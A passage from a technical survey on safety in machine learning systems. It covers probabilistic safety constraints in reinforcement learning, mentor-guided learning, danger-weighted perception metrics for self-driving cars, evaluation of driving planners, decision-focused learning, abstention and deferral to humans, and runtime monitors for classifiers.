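*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) considers a limit on average safety across the steps of a run and notes that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient for the whole run to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 1 percent and 500 steps, every run can contain five unsafe steps and still meet the limit, so the probability of a completely safe run can be zero. Mestres and colleagues instead divide δ by the number of steps, so that the expected number of unsafe steps in a whole run is at most 0.01.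 This is sufficient because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't be larger than the expected number of unsafe steps.

This constraint is stricter than the requirement. If violations typically last 20 steps, limiting the expected number of steps in violation to 0.01 allows a violation in only one run in 2,000, although the requirement allowed one in 100. Mestres and colleagues also gave later steps slightly less weight than earlier ones because this worked better in practice, but it slightly weakens the guarantee.

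Researchers trained a humanoid robot in simulation to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Both then worked on real hardware without further training. In simulation, the robots violated the limits much less often than with ordinary training and earned similar rewards. On the squatting task, ordinary training with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well if the researchers chose the right penalty, but they knew of no way to find it in advance.

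The experiments did not meet the conditions of the mathematical guarantee, which requires enough runs to estimate the violation rate accurately before each update. The formula requires about 120,000 runs per update to estimate a probability to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, and many more to estimate the slopes of a large network. Estimating the probability to within 0.0001 with the same confidence would require about 1.2 billion runs per update.

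All these methods depend on violations happening often enough during training to learn from. Suppose the limit is one collision per 10,000 trips and each update uses 1,000 simulated trips. If the policy is exactly at the limit, about 90 percent of updates will include no collision, and the procedure will lower the penalty each time. When a collision does occur, the measured rate is at least ten times the limit, and the penalty jumps. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes better use of the few bad runs by fitting a statistical model of extreme values to the largest costs and replaying those runs more often. The method significantly reduced violations during training, but it too needs some large costs to extrapolate from. A later section covers the separate problem of how many tests it takes to show that a finished system meets such a limit.

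### Scores for rules over time

Some requirements concern the order and timing of events, such as "always stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian" or "stop within 3 seconds of the light turning red". Engineers can write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language that also gives each rule a numerical score. For "always", the score is the smallest margin during the run. If d_t is the distance in metres at step t, the score for the pedestrian rule is

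$$\rho=\min_t\,(d_t-2)$$

Distances of 5, 3, 1.5 and 4 metres give a score of −0.5, which means the car broke the rule by half a metre. For "eventually", the score is the largest margin, since one success is enough.

The minimum depends only on the worst step, so the optimizer gets no information from the others. Designers can replace it with a smooth version:

$$\tilde\rho=-\frac{1}{k}\log\sum_t e^{-k(d_t-2)}$$

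With k = 2, the four distances give −0.53, close to the exact score, and every step has some influence. But the approximation gets worse as the run gets longer. If the car stays 3 metres away for 1,000 steps, the exact score is +1 and the smooth score is −2.45, which wrongly indicates a violation. Raising k to 100 brings the smooth score to 0.93, but steps that are even slightly better than the worst one again have little influence.

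If the designer averages the score over runs, generous margins in some runs can again offset a violation in another. If 99 runs keep the rule with a margin of 1 and one run breaks it by 10, the average is +0.89. The designer can prevent this by counting every positive score as zero or by applying CVaR to the scores. A rule that combines a distance with a speed also needs a common scale, so the designer again has to decide how many metres count the same as one kilometre per hour.

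*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a simpler score. Each state gets a penalty of 0 if it satisfies the rule and 1 if it doesn't, so the total is zero exactly when no state in the run breaks the rule. This penalty isn't differentiable, but reinforcement learning can still use it because the agent learns from the penalties for the actions it tries. The agent therefore has to break the rule while learning, and the method's promise of safety applies only after training has converged.

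### Surviving every step

When a single failure ends everything, the probability of surviving a whole period is the product of the probabilities of surviving each step. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before, then

$$P(\text{no catastrophe in } T \text{ steps})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t$$

An agent that survives each step with probability 0.9999 has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. For a 99 percent chance, its failure probability per step must be no more than about one in a million. Averaging over steps can hide the risk of failing somewhere in the run. An agent that is perfectly safe on 9,999 steps and certain to fail on the last also averages 0.9999, but it has no chance of surviving all 10,000.

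An agent can't learn to maximize this product by trial and error, since its first serious mistake may be irreparable. It also never observes μ_t, only whether a catastrophe happened. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) therefore gives the agent a mentor. At each step, the agent can act on its own or ask what the mentor would do. The goal is for both the gap between the mentor's chance of survival and the agent's, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, to shrink to zero as the number of steps grows.

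They assume that advice carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. In symbols, if the mentor's policy is π and the agent uses the advice for situation x′ in situation x, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them:

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Even so, the first theorem shows that for any agent that asks for advice on a vanishing share of steps, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from advice in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections,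 so it has to guess there. If it guesses wrong half the time, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they cut the chance of avoiding a catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. This rules out policies that switch arbitrarily between ever more sections. The agent mostly follows what it has learned and occasionally asks at random to keep learning. It always asks when a situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. Plaut and colleagues prove that the survival gap and the rate at which the agent asks questions then both go to zero. The guarantee only compares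 the agent with its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to agents that must also do something useful. Their agent earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when some actions have permanent effects. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must perfectly measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which remains a major open problem. The need for help also declines very slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the main term in their bound, ignoring constants, still allows questions on about half of the first million steps, compared with about 72 percent for the 2024 algorithm.

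Experiments confirm that deciding when to ask for help is difficult. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including video games and a robot arm. Each agent had mastered its training tasks alone, then faced unfamiliar tasks with an expert who could take over in exchange for a penalty. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a near-optimal policy trained on the test tasks. The study measured reward minus the penalties, not catastrophes, so its results don't directly test the survival theorem. The paper attributes the gap to the simple class of decision rules that the methods considered, because choosing better among those rules would not have closed it.

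## When a component's error and the system's harm come apart

Most of the objectives described so far require someone to decide how much each error matters. For a component inside a larger system, that depends on what the rest of the system does with its output. Suppose a car is driving forwards and its object detector misses two objects, giving each a probability of 0.05. One is a van parked behind the car, and the other is a pedestrian crossing ahead. Each miss adds 3.0 to the logarithmic loss and lowers recall by the same amount. Missing the van does no harm, because the planner, the software that chooses the car's path, would have chosen the same path if the van had been detected. Missing the pedestrian can cause the car to hit them. If the car were reversing, the van would be the dangerous miss.

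### The same detector with three controllers

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) simulated a car following another vehicle along a lane. Two neural networks estimated the car's distance from the vehicle ahead and from the centre of the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six weather conditions and three steering controllers. When the simulator supplied the exact distances, the car was safe in all 54. With the networks' estimates, it hit the other vehicle or left its lane in 45 scenarios, all except those in clear weather.

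The researchers then changed the controller's input without changing the networks. They trained another model on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. Given an estimate, this model returns a set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest. If the networks estimate that the vehicle is 20 metres ahead and the set runs from 14 to 23 metres, the car drives as if the gap were 14 metres. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the drives took only 2.8 percent longer on average than with exact distances.

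Miao and colleagues proved that the corrected car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and the controller is safe when given exact distances. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time, and they attribute the 12 remaining failures to the times it did not. The consequences also depended on the controller. With the same networks and correction, one was safe in all 15 bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 and the third in 6.

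### Metrics that weigh errors by danger

Engineers often have to compare detectors before they have a complete car to test them in. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, proposed a score for this purpose. Each object gets a criticality c between 0 and 1, based mainly on how soon and how closely its path will meet the car's. A missed object also gets a weight w, which is its criticality multiplied by the likely severity of a collision. With the worst miss first, the score is

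$$S=1-\frac{16w_0+4w_1+w_2+\dots+w_n}{16c_0+4c_1+c_2+\dots+c_n}$$

Suppose the parked van has a criticality of 0 and the pedestrian a criticality of 1. For a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h, the paper's injury formulas give an 80 percent chance of death or serious injury, which corresponds to a severity of 0.64. Two detectors that each miss one of the two objects have the same recall, 50 percent, but the one that misses the pedestrian scores 0.36 and the one that misses the van scores 1.

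The severity scale is debatable. At 30 km/h, the same formulas give the pedestrian a 34 percent chance of death or serious injury, but Gamerdinger and colleagues treat any chance below 50 percent as no harm and assign it a severity below 0.4.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier metric that Gamerdinger and colleagues built on. It predicts whether an object will come closer than a safe distance while the car brakes. If the detector misses such an object, the metric multiplies the score for that moment by a factor that depends on the likely injury: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.5 for a serious injury and 0 for a probable death. One probably fatal miss therefore reduces the score for that moment to 0, however many other objects the detector found, whereas the newer score gives partial credit.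 Gamerdinger and colleagues object that the older metric includes factors that largely measure the same thing, and that its rule for safe distances works less well in dangerous situations.

Both metrics require the true position of every object, which labelled recordings provide but a car on the road doesn't have, so Miao and colleagues had to estimate a set of possible states. The metrics also leave out the planner and any other sensors, so they can't show whether the rest of the car would have compensated for a miss.

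### A loss that favours the near side of an object

A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. Detectors usually mark each object with a box, and engineers measure the box's accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a car 4 metres long is centred 10 metres ahead. The predicted box has an IoU of 0.6 whether it is 1 metre too close or 1 metre too far away, but a box that is too far away could make the planner brake too late.

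Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, give more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. If ρ is the distance from the car to a point on the object and ρ_c the distance to the object's centre, the point's weight is

$$\omega=\left(\frac{\rho_c}{\rho}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Write G for the true box, P for the predicted box, A for ordinary area and W for weighted area. Their measure, ego-centric IoU, is

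$$\text{EC-IoU}=\frac{W(P\cap G)}{W(G)+A(P)-A(P\cap G)}$$

With α = 4, the box that is too close scores about 0.72 and the one that is too far about 0.47. The training loss for detection then has two terms, the usual penalty on errors in the box's coordinates and one that shrinks as EC-IoU rises:

$$L_{det}=L_{\ell_1}+L_{\text{EC-IoU}}$$

Like the asymmetric loss for aircraft collision avoidance, this penalizes errors more heavily in the harmful direction. It doesn't solve the problem of the van and the pedestrian, because it compares parts of the same object and needs a predicted box. Liao and colleagues suggest adding time to collision and other road users' intentions in future work.

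Their comparisons show that standard metrics are a poor guide to safety. In earlier simulations, they measured how closely detectors' scores tracked the collision rates of the cars using them. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, the usual benchmark score, and 0.93 for a combined score that also checks whether each box covers the object from the car's viewpoint and is no farther away than the object. In their 2026 tests, the detectors PGD and BEVFusion did well on standard metrics but were weaker on the safety measure.

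The discrepancy was larger in a test at a road junction, where adding roadside lidar to a car's own lidar raised average precision from 57.0 to 67.5 percent for objects visible from the car. When the researchers matched boxes by EC-IoU instead, precision rose only from 55.1 to 55.8 percent, partly because the combined system tended to place objects slightly too far away. When cameras were added to both, most of the gain remained.

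Liao and colleagues then put the new loss into SparseDrive, a model that learns detection, prediction and planning together. They changed only the detection term and averaged the results of ten training runs for each version.

| | Standard loss | With EC-IoU, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall detection score | 52.43% | 51.46% |
| Average distance from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m |
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.078% |

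The collision rate fell by nearly 30 percent, while both standard measures, detection score and distance, got slightly worse. An engineer who used either measure to choose between the two versions would have picked the one with more collisions.

The test used nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives, and counted a collision when the planned path overlapped the recorded position of another road user. The validation set has about 6,000 scored moments, so the two rates correspond to roughly seven and five collisions per run. Liao and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. SparseDrive also never drove the paths it planned, so the result is limited evidence about safety on the road.

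### Scoring a recording and scoring a drive

Open-loop scoring gives a model recorded sensor data and compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. The next image comes from the recording, whatever the model plans. In closed-loop scoring, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions determine what it encounters next. A model that steers slightly too far left in every image may have a small open-loop error but leave the road in a closed loop.

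Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering models for *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* and used a simulator to measure each model's squared error and the share of trips it completed. Among the half with the lowest error, the correlation between the two measures had a size of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Two models had similar errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such a mistake is brief, so it hardly changes the average error.

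Recordings from a forward camera also mostly show the road as seen from a car that is driving correctly. When Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras angled 30 degrees to the sides, which resemble the view from a car that has gone off course, the correlation rose to 0.77. Changing the metric helped too. The model with the lowest squared error was the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons, while counting only errors that were large relative to the steering required identified the best driver in 10 of the 12.

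*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The two kinds of score, which run from 0 to 100, moved in opposite directions.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained to predict the human's path | 86 | 54 |
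| Rule-based, simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| Hybrid of the two | 84 | 92 |

The learned planner accumulated small errors until it left the road. The rule-based planner lost open-loop points for safe choices that differed from the human driver's, such as taking another lane. The simulated car uses only the first two seconds of a planned path, so in the hybrid planner, Dauner and colleagues let a neural network adjust the rest. This doubled the open-loop score without changing the driving.

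nuPlan gives every planner the exact positions of other road users, so these results exclude errors in perception. The benchmark's own paper, *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), also warns that simulated traffic follows rules similar to those of a simple rule-based planner, which may favour such planners. This can't explain the whole gap, because the rule-based planner scored 93 when the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements.

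On nuScenes, a model can score well without camera images. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a command such as "turn left". Its average distance from the human path was 0.35 metres and its collision rate was 0.37 percent, about the same as leading models with cameras. Nearly three quarters of the dataset is driving straight ahead. The network left the road more often than the best camera-based model, but the usual metrics don't record this. In an earlier test of a similar network, *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) found that camera-based methods had lower collision rates. The collision rate that Liao and colleagues lowered is therefore more informative than distance, but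 it comes from a benchmark with few difficult situations.

Newer open-loop scores check for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress rather than only measuring distance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between one such score, from the NAVSIM benchmark, and closed-loop driving in a simulator. The methods also differed in their sensors and training data. For distance error, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven methods, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. With so few methods, neither value is distinguishable from zero. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers at Waymo found that open-loop loss tracks closed-loop failures within a single family of models, but not across families.

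One of the eight, SafeDrive, estimates the risk of a collision with each road user at each moment of a planned path. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports collisions in only 61 of 12,146 open-loop scenes. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ranking to penalties for slow driving, but they also state that slow driving is reported separately under the scoring rules behind these results, so the cause is unclear.

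Closed-loop scores don't directly measure harm either. Under the simulator's other set of rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a trip by 0.5, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

Simulators also struggle to reproduce rare events, such as a scooter falling into the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,021 short recordings of such events from Waymo's cars. In a sample of 6.4 million miles, software flagged 0.1 percent of the driving as unusual, and human reviewers kept about a third of that.

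For each situation, trained raters scored three possible paths from 0 to 10. If a model's path stays close enough to a path that raters gave s points, it also gets s points. Beyond that it gets

$$s\times 0.1^{\,r-1}$$

where r is the distance between the paths divided by the allowed distance. At 40 km/h or more, the allowance three seconds ahead is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores 6.3. The model gets the best score it can earn from any of the three paths, so it can match a good alternative to what the human did. Across 19 submitted models, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between this score and distance error.

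The ratings still depend on a choice about how heavily to penalize each fault. Raters deduct two points for a safety violation and one for needless braking, though they can deduct more if a path has several faults. No path scores below 4, so choosing a disastrous path in one scene out of 100 would lower a model's average score by at most 0.06 points. The gap between two of the best submissions was about 0.2. The score is also open-loop, and *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends treating all such scores as auxiliary, because they can't measure whether a car recovers from its own mistakes.

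### Training through the decision

Instead of designing a loss that approximates the harm, engineers can include the system's decision in training. Let z*(ŷ) be the action the system takes when the model predicts ŷ, and c(z, y) the cost of action z when the true outcome is y. Decision-focused learning searches for the parameters that minimize the average cost of the resulting actions:

$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(z^*(f_w(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

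Suppose an electricity company generates exactly as much power as its model forecasts. Demand is equally likely to be 80 or 120 units. Each missing unit costs $50, and each surplus unit costs $0.50. A forecast of 100 minimizes the average squared error, but it leaves the company 20 units short half the time and costs $505 on average. A forecast of 120 has twice the average squared error but costs $10 on average.

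Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017) tested this approach on real electricity demand in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, with the same 100-to-1 cost ratio. Their network's forecasts were less accurate than those of a network trained on squared error, but its schedules cost 38.6 percent less. Much of that saving came from taking the costs into account at all, since the schedules cost only 8.6 percent less than those of a network trained on squared errors weighted by cost.

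To adjust the parameters, the optimizer must compute how a small change in the prediction changes the action. If the action is a choice between braking and driving on, it usually doesn't change, so the slope is zero, as it is for a count of missed pedestrians. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* replaces the true loss with a substitute that an optimizer can lower.

A model trained this way depends on one decision rule and one set of costs. The forecast of 120 is a poor estimate of demand, useful only because the company generates exactly what the model predicts. If the operators later add a 20 percent reserve, they will generate 144 units and waste at least 24 every time. If surplus power turns out to damage equipment and also costs $50 a unit, the forecast of 120 costs $1,000 on average. For a car, the training objective would have to include the planner and the reactions of other road users.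 A mistake in either would affect what the detector learns, and an update to the planner could require retraining.

Elkan's method avoids some of this dependence. If the model assigns equal probability to 80 and 120, the company can work out that it should generate 120, and can revise that decision when the costs change. Decision-focused learning is more useful when the model can't represent all the probabilities accurately.

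### Predicting cost instead of illness

All these methods assume that the recorded outcome y is the one that matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where it wasn't. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care over the following year, and patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

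The algorithm predicted cost well, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Spending was about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The algorithm therefore ranked them below white patients with the same need. Predicting cost more accurately, or penalizing underestimates of cost more heavily, would have preserved this gap.

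The researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14 percent of those in the top 3 percent of scores when the target was total cost, and 27 percent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent. Counting conditions can still understate how sick some patients are, because people who seldom see a doctor are less likely to have a diagnosis on record.

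## Training a component for a system that must survive its errors

The harm from an error also depends on whether another part of the system catches it. Suppose an older pedestrian detector is wrong on 1 percent of images but is usually unsure when it is wrong, so the car's checks catch 99 percent of its errors. A newer detector is wrong on 0.5 percent of images but is often confident when wrong, so the checks catch only half of its errors. If a caught error has a harm of 1, because the car slows down, and an uncaught error has a harm of 10,000, the average harm per image is about 1 for the older detector and about 25 for the newer one.

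A component in a fault-tolerant system should make few errors, and the rest of the system should be able to catch the ones it makes. According to the National Academies, the right accuracy target for a component depends partly on how much it would cost to handle its errors elsewhere in the design.

### When a model should refuse to answer

With abstention, the model gives no output and the system falls back on something else. Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a refusal c. If the model's most probable label has probability p, giving that label has an expected cost of 1 − p. Refusing is at least as cheap when 1 − p is c or more, so the model should refuse when

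$$p\le 1-c$$

Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a model should answer only when p, the probability that its most probable label is right, is above 1 − c, where c is the penalty for refusing divided by the penalty for an error. If refusing is penalized a fifth as much as an error, the model should answer only when p is above 0.8. With two possible labels, the more probable one is right at least half the time, so the model should never refuse when c is above 0.5. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which c can vary from input to input.

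The same comparison works when some errors are worse than others. Suppose the braking car's loss is 10,000 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm, and 0.3 for handing over to a fallback, whether or not a person is ahead. The car should drive on if the probability of a person is below about 1 in 33,000, brake hard if it is above 0.7, and hand over in between.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But the rule makes the same decisions with estimated probabilities as long as each estimate is on the correct side of the threshold. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes, at a threshold of 0.8 it makes no difference whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

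Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, describe the ideal classifier as one that omits every wrong output and gives all the others. This doesn't make the classifier more accurate, but it turns errors into omissions, which the system can prepare for. They added checks on inputs, outputs or both to ordinary classifiers and tested the combinations on data that included unfamiliar cases. The table shows three of the results.

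| Task | Wrong outputs before | Wrong outputs after | Outputs omitted | Share of omissions that would have been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting network attacks | 12.3% | 2.3% | 24.5% | 41% |
| Detecting leaks in a control system | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% | 99% |
| Classifying small photographs | 40.8% | 13.9% | 52.4% | 51% |

The leak detector comes close to the ideal. The photograph classifier makes a third as many errors as before, but it now answers correctly only 34 percent of the time, down from 59 percent.

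### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a model to refuse to make a prediction. The input can be ambiguous, like a shape in fog that could be a person or a post. More training data may not help, because the image may not contain the information needed to decide. The input can also be novel, or very different from the training examples, for instance because a sensor has broken or conditions have changed since training.

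Chow's rule works well on ambiguous inputs, because a good model gives both labels a substantial probability. On novel inputs, the model's probabilities can be badly wrong. Suppose a linear classifier has a score that rises by 2 for each unit of distance from the boundary. Its probability for the chosen label is 0.88 at distance 1 and 0.99995 at distance 5. If all the training examples lie within distance 3, the classifier gives its highest probabilities to inputs outside the range of its training data.

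Varshney warns against using distance from the decision boundary to decide when a model should refuse to predict where training data is sparse, and recommends sending rare combinations of features to a person every time. Neural networks have a similar weakness. Zoppi and colleagues cite a proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that a common type of network almost always gives high-confidence outputs far from its training data.

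In the leak data, about 12 percent of the test cases came from a type of leak that was missing from the training set, and these probably account for nearly all of the classifier's errors. When Zoppi and colleagues set the classifier to withhold any output with confidence below 80 percent, it withheld only 0.01 percent of its outputs, and the error rate stayed at 12.6 percent. The result in the table came from a separate check on the inputs.

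### Deferring to a person

Chow's rule gives a refusal a fixed cost, but if a person takes over, the cost depends on how well that person handles the case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore train for the error rate of the classifier and the person together. Let h(x) be the classifier's label, m the person's, and r(x) equal 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't. The system's loss is

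$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(x)\ne y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\mathbb{1}[m\ne y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\big]$$

The best policy is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the input. This is Chow's rule with c replaced by the person's chance of error.

The loss counts errors, so an optimizer can't lower it directly. Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the list of labels and use a smooth substitute:

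$$L_{CE}=-\log q_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}(x)$$

Here q_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and q_⊥ is the probability it assigns to deferring. When the person is wrong, only the first term remains, so the model has to learn the answer itself.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the most accurate classifier first and deciding afterwards when to defer can fail. Suppose most cases are hard for a simple classifier but easy for the person, and the rest would be easy for the classifier if its training concentrated on them. A classifier trained on all the cases compromises and does badly on both groups. In 200 simulated problems of this kind, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the classifier first. This required removing the first term of the loss wherever the person was right, so that the classifier was no longer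 trained to predict those cases. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proposes a loss with a similar purpose, which lets the model either learn the answer or defer without penalty when the person is right.

In a test on small photographs, a simulated annotator was right 95.2 percent of the time. With joint training, the classifier labeled about half the images itself with 99.2 percent accuracy, and the whole system was right 96.3 percent of the time. With separate training, the classifier labeled 79 percent of the images itself, and the system was right 95.1 percent of the time, no better than the annotator alone.

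Testing the classifier and the person separately may not show how they perform together. Mozannar and Sontag also studied a filter for offensive tweets and measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator. When they trained the classifier separately and combined the two by confidence, the gap rose to 0.45.

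A classifier that leaves some cases to a person may be poor at those cases, so the system depends on the person staying as reliable as they were when the classifier was trained. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 percent in the early morning to 71.7 percent in the late morning. Mou and colleagues give the deferral rule the person's recent record of right and wrong answers, which improved accuracy in tests with simulated experts. In use, the record includes only deferred cases whose answers somebody has already verified.

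Learned deferral can also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned methods with five that estimate uncertainty separately, using about 100,000 retinal photographs, only 3 percent of which showed the eye disease glaucoma. One learned method mostly deferred the images with glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. When the researchers added noise to the images, that method tended to defer the ones it would have classified correctly.

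Some of the separate methods performed better. The best, SWAG, samples many plausible sets of parameters and measures how much their predictions differ. Another, which switches off random parts of the network, did badly throughout. These results come from one dataset, and neither learned method modelled a particular doctor. On photographs from an unfamiliar camera, none of the models classified well enough for the researchers to study deferral.

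### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor checks at run time whether another component's output can be trusted. Many monitors look for inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that networks do well on familiar inputs and badly on others. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor should instead detect wrong outputs, because one that looks for unusual inputs can discard a correct output for an unusual image and let through an error on an ordinary one.

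The line between usual and unusual inputs is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 percent to 80, 55 and 38 percent. Engineers would have to choose arbitrarily which of these images count as unusual.

To find out how much this matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of unusual inputs on 54 combinations of two networks and 27 sets of unusual images. The sets contained unfamiliar objects, familiar objects in altered images, or images changed deliberately to fool the network. In most combinations, the perfect detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors. It did worse on altered and deliberately changed images than on unfamiliar objects.

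The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar inputs misses also depends on how common those inputs are. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 6 percent of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector misses about 6 percent of the errors. If only 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, which is more like ordinary use, it misses about 86 percent.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. The monitor that caught the most wrong outputs didn't stand out at detecting unusual inputs. It draws boxes around the internal feature values the network produced on its training images, and rejects any input whose values fall outside them. Building the boxes without the training images the network got wrong raised the share of errors this monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent, with hardly any more false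 alarms.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) explains that many existing detectors test whether a network's internal features are atypical or its prediction unconfident, rather than directly testing whether the input is unusual. The National Academies add that a network learns only the features its task requires. If the task never required distinguishing a flooded road from a wet one, the network may represent the two identically, and a monitor that uses those features will then miss the flood.

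Under European aviation guidance, developers should monitor a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) explains that the internal check is needed because an image can look valid and produce a confident output even when the features the model normally relies on are absent.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the system was designed for. The second checked simple image properties such as brightness, and the third put boxes around the network's internal features. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the test images.

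| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs caught (% of all images) | Wrong outputs let through | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Internal features | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of all images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, equal to 9.7 percent of all images, but they also rejected 41 percent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors equal to about 8.2 percent. Among the images the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong about 18 percent of the time. The monitor of internal features had the highest share of actual errors among the outputs it rejected, at 38 percent.

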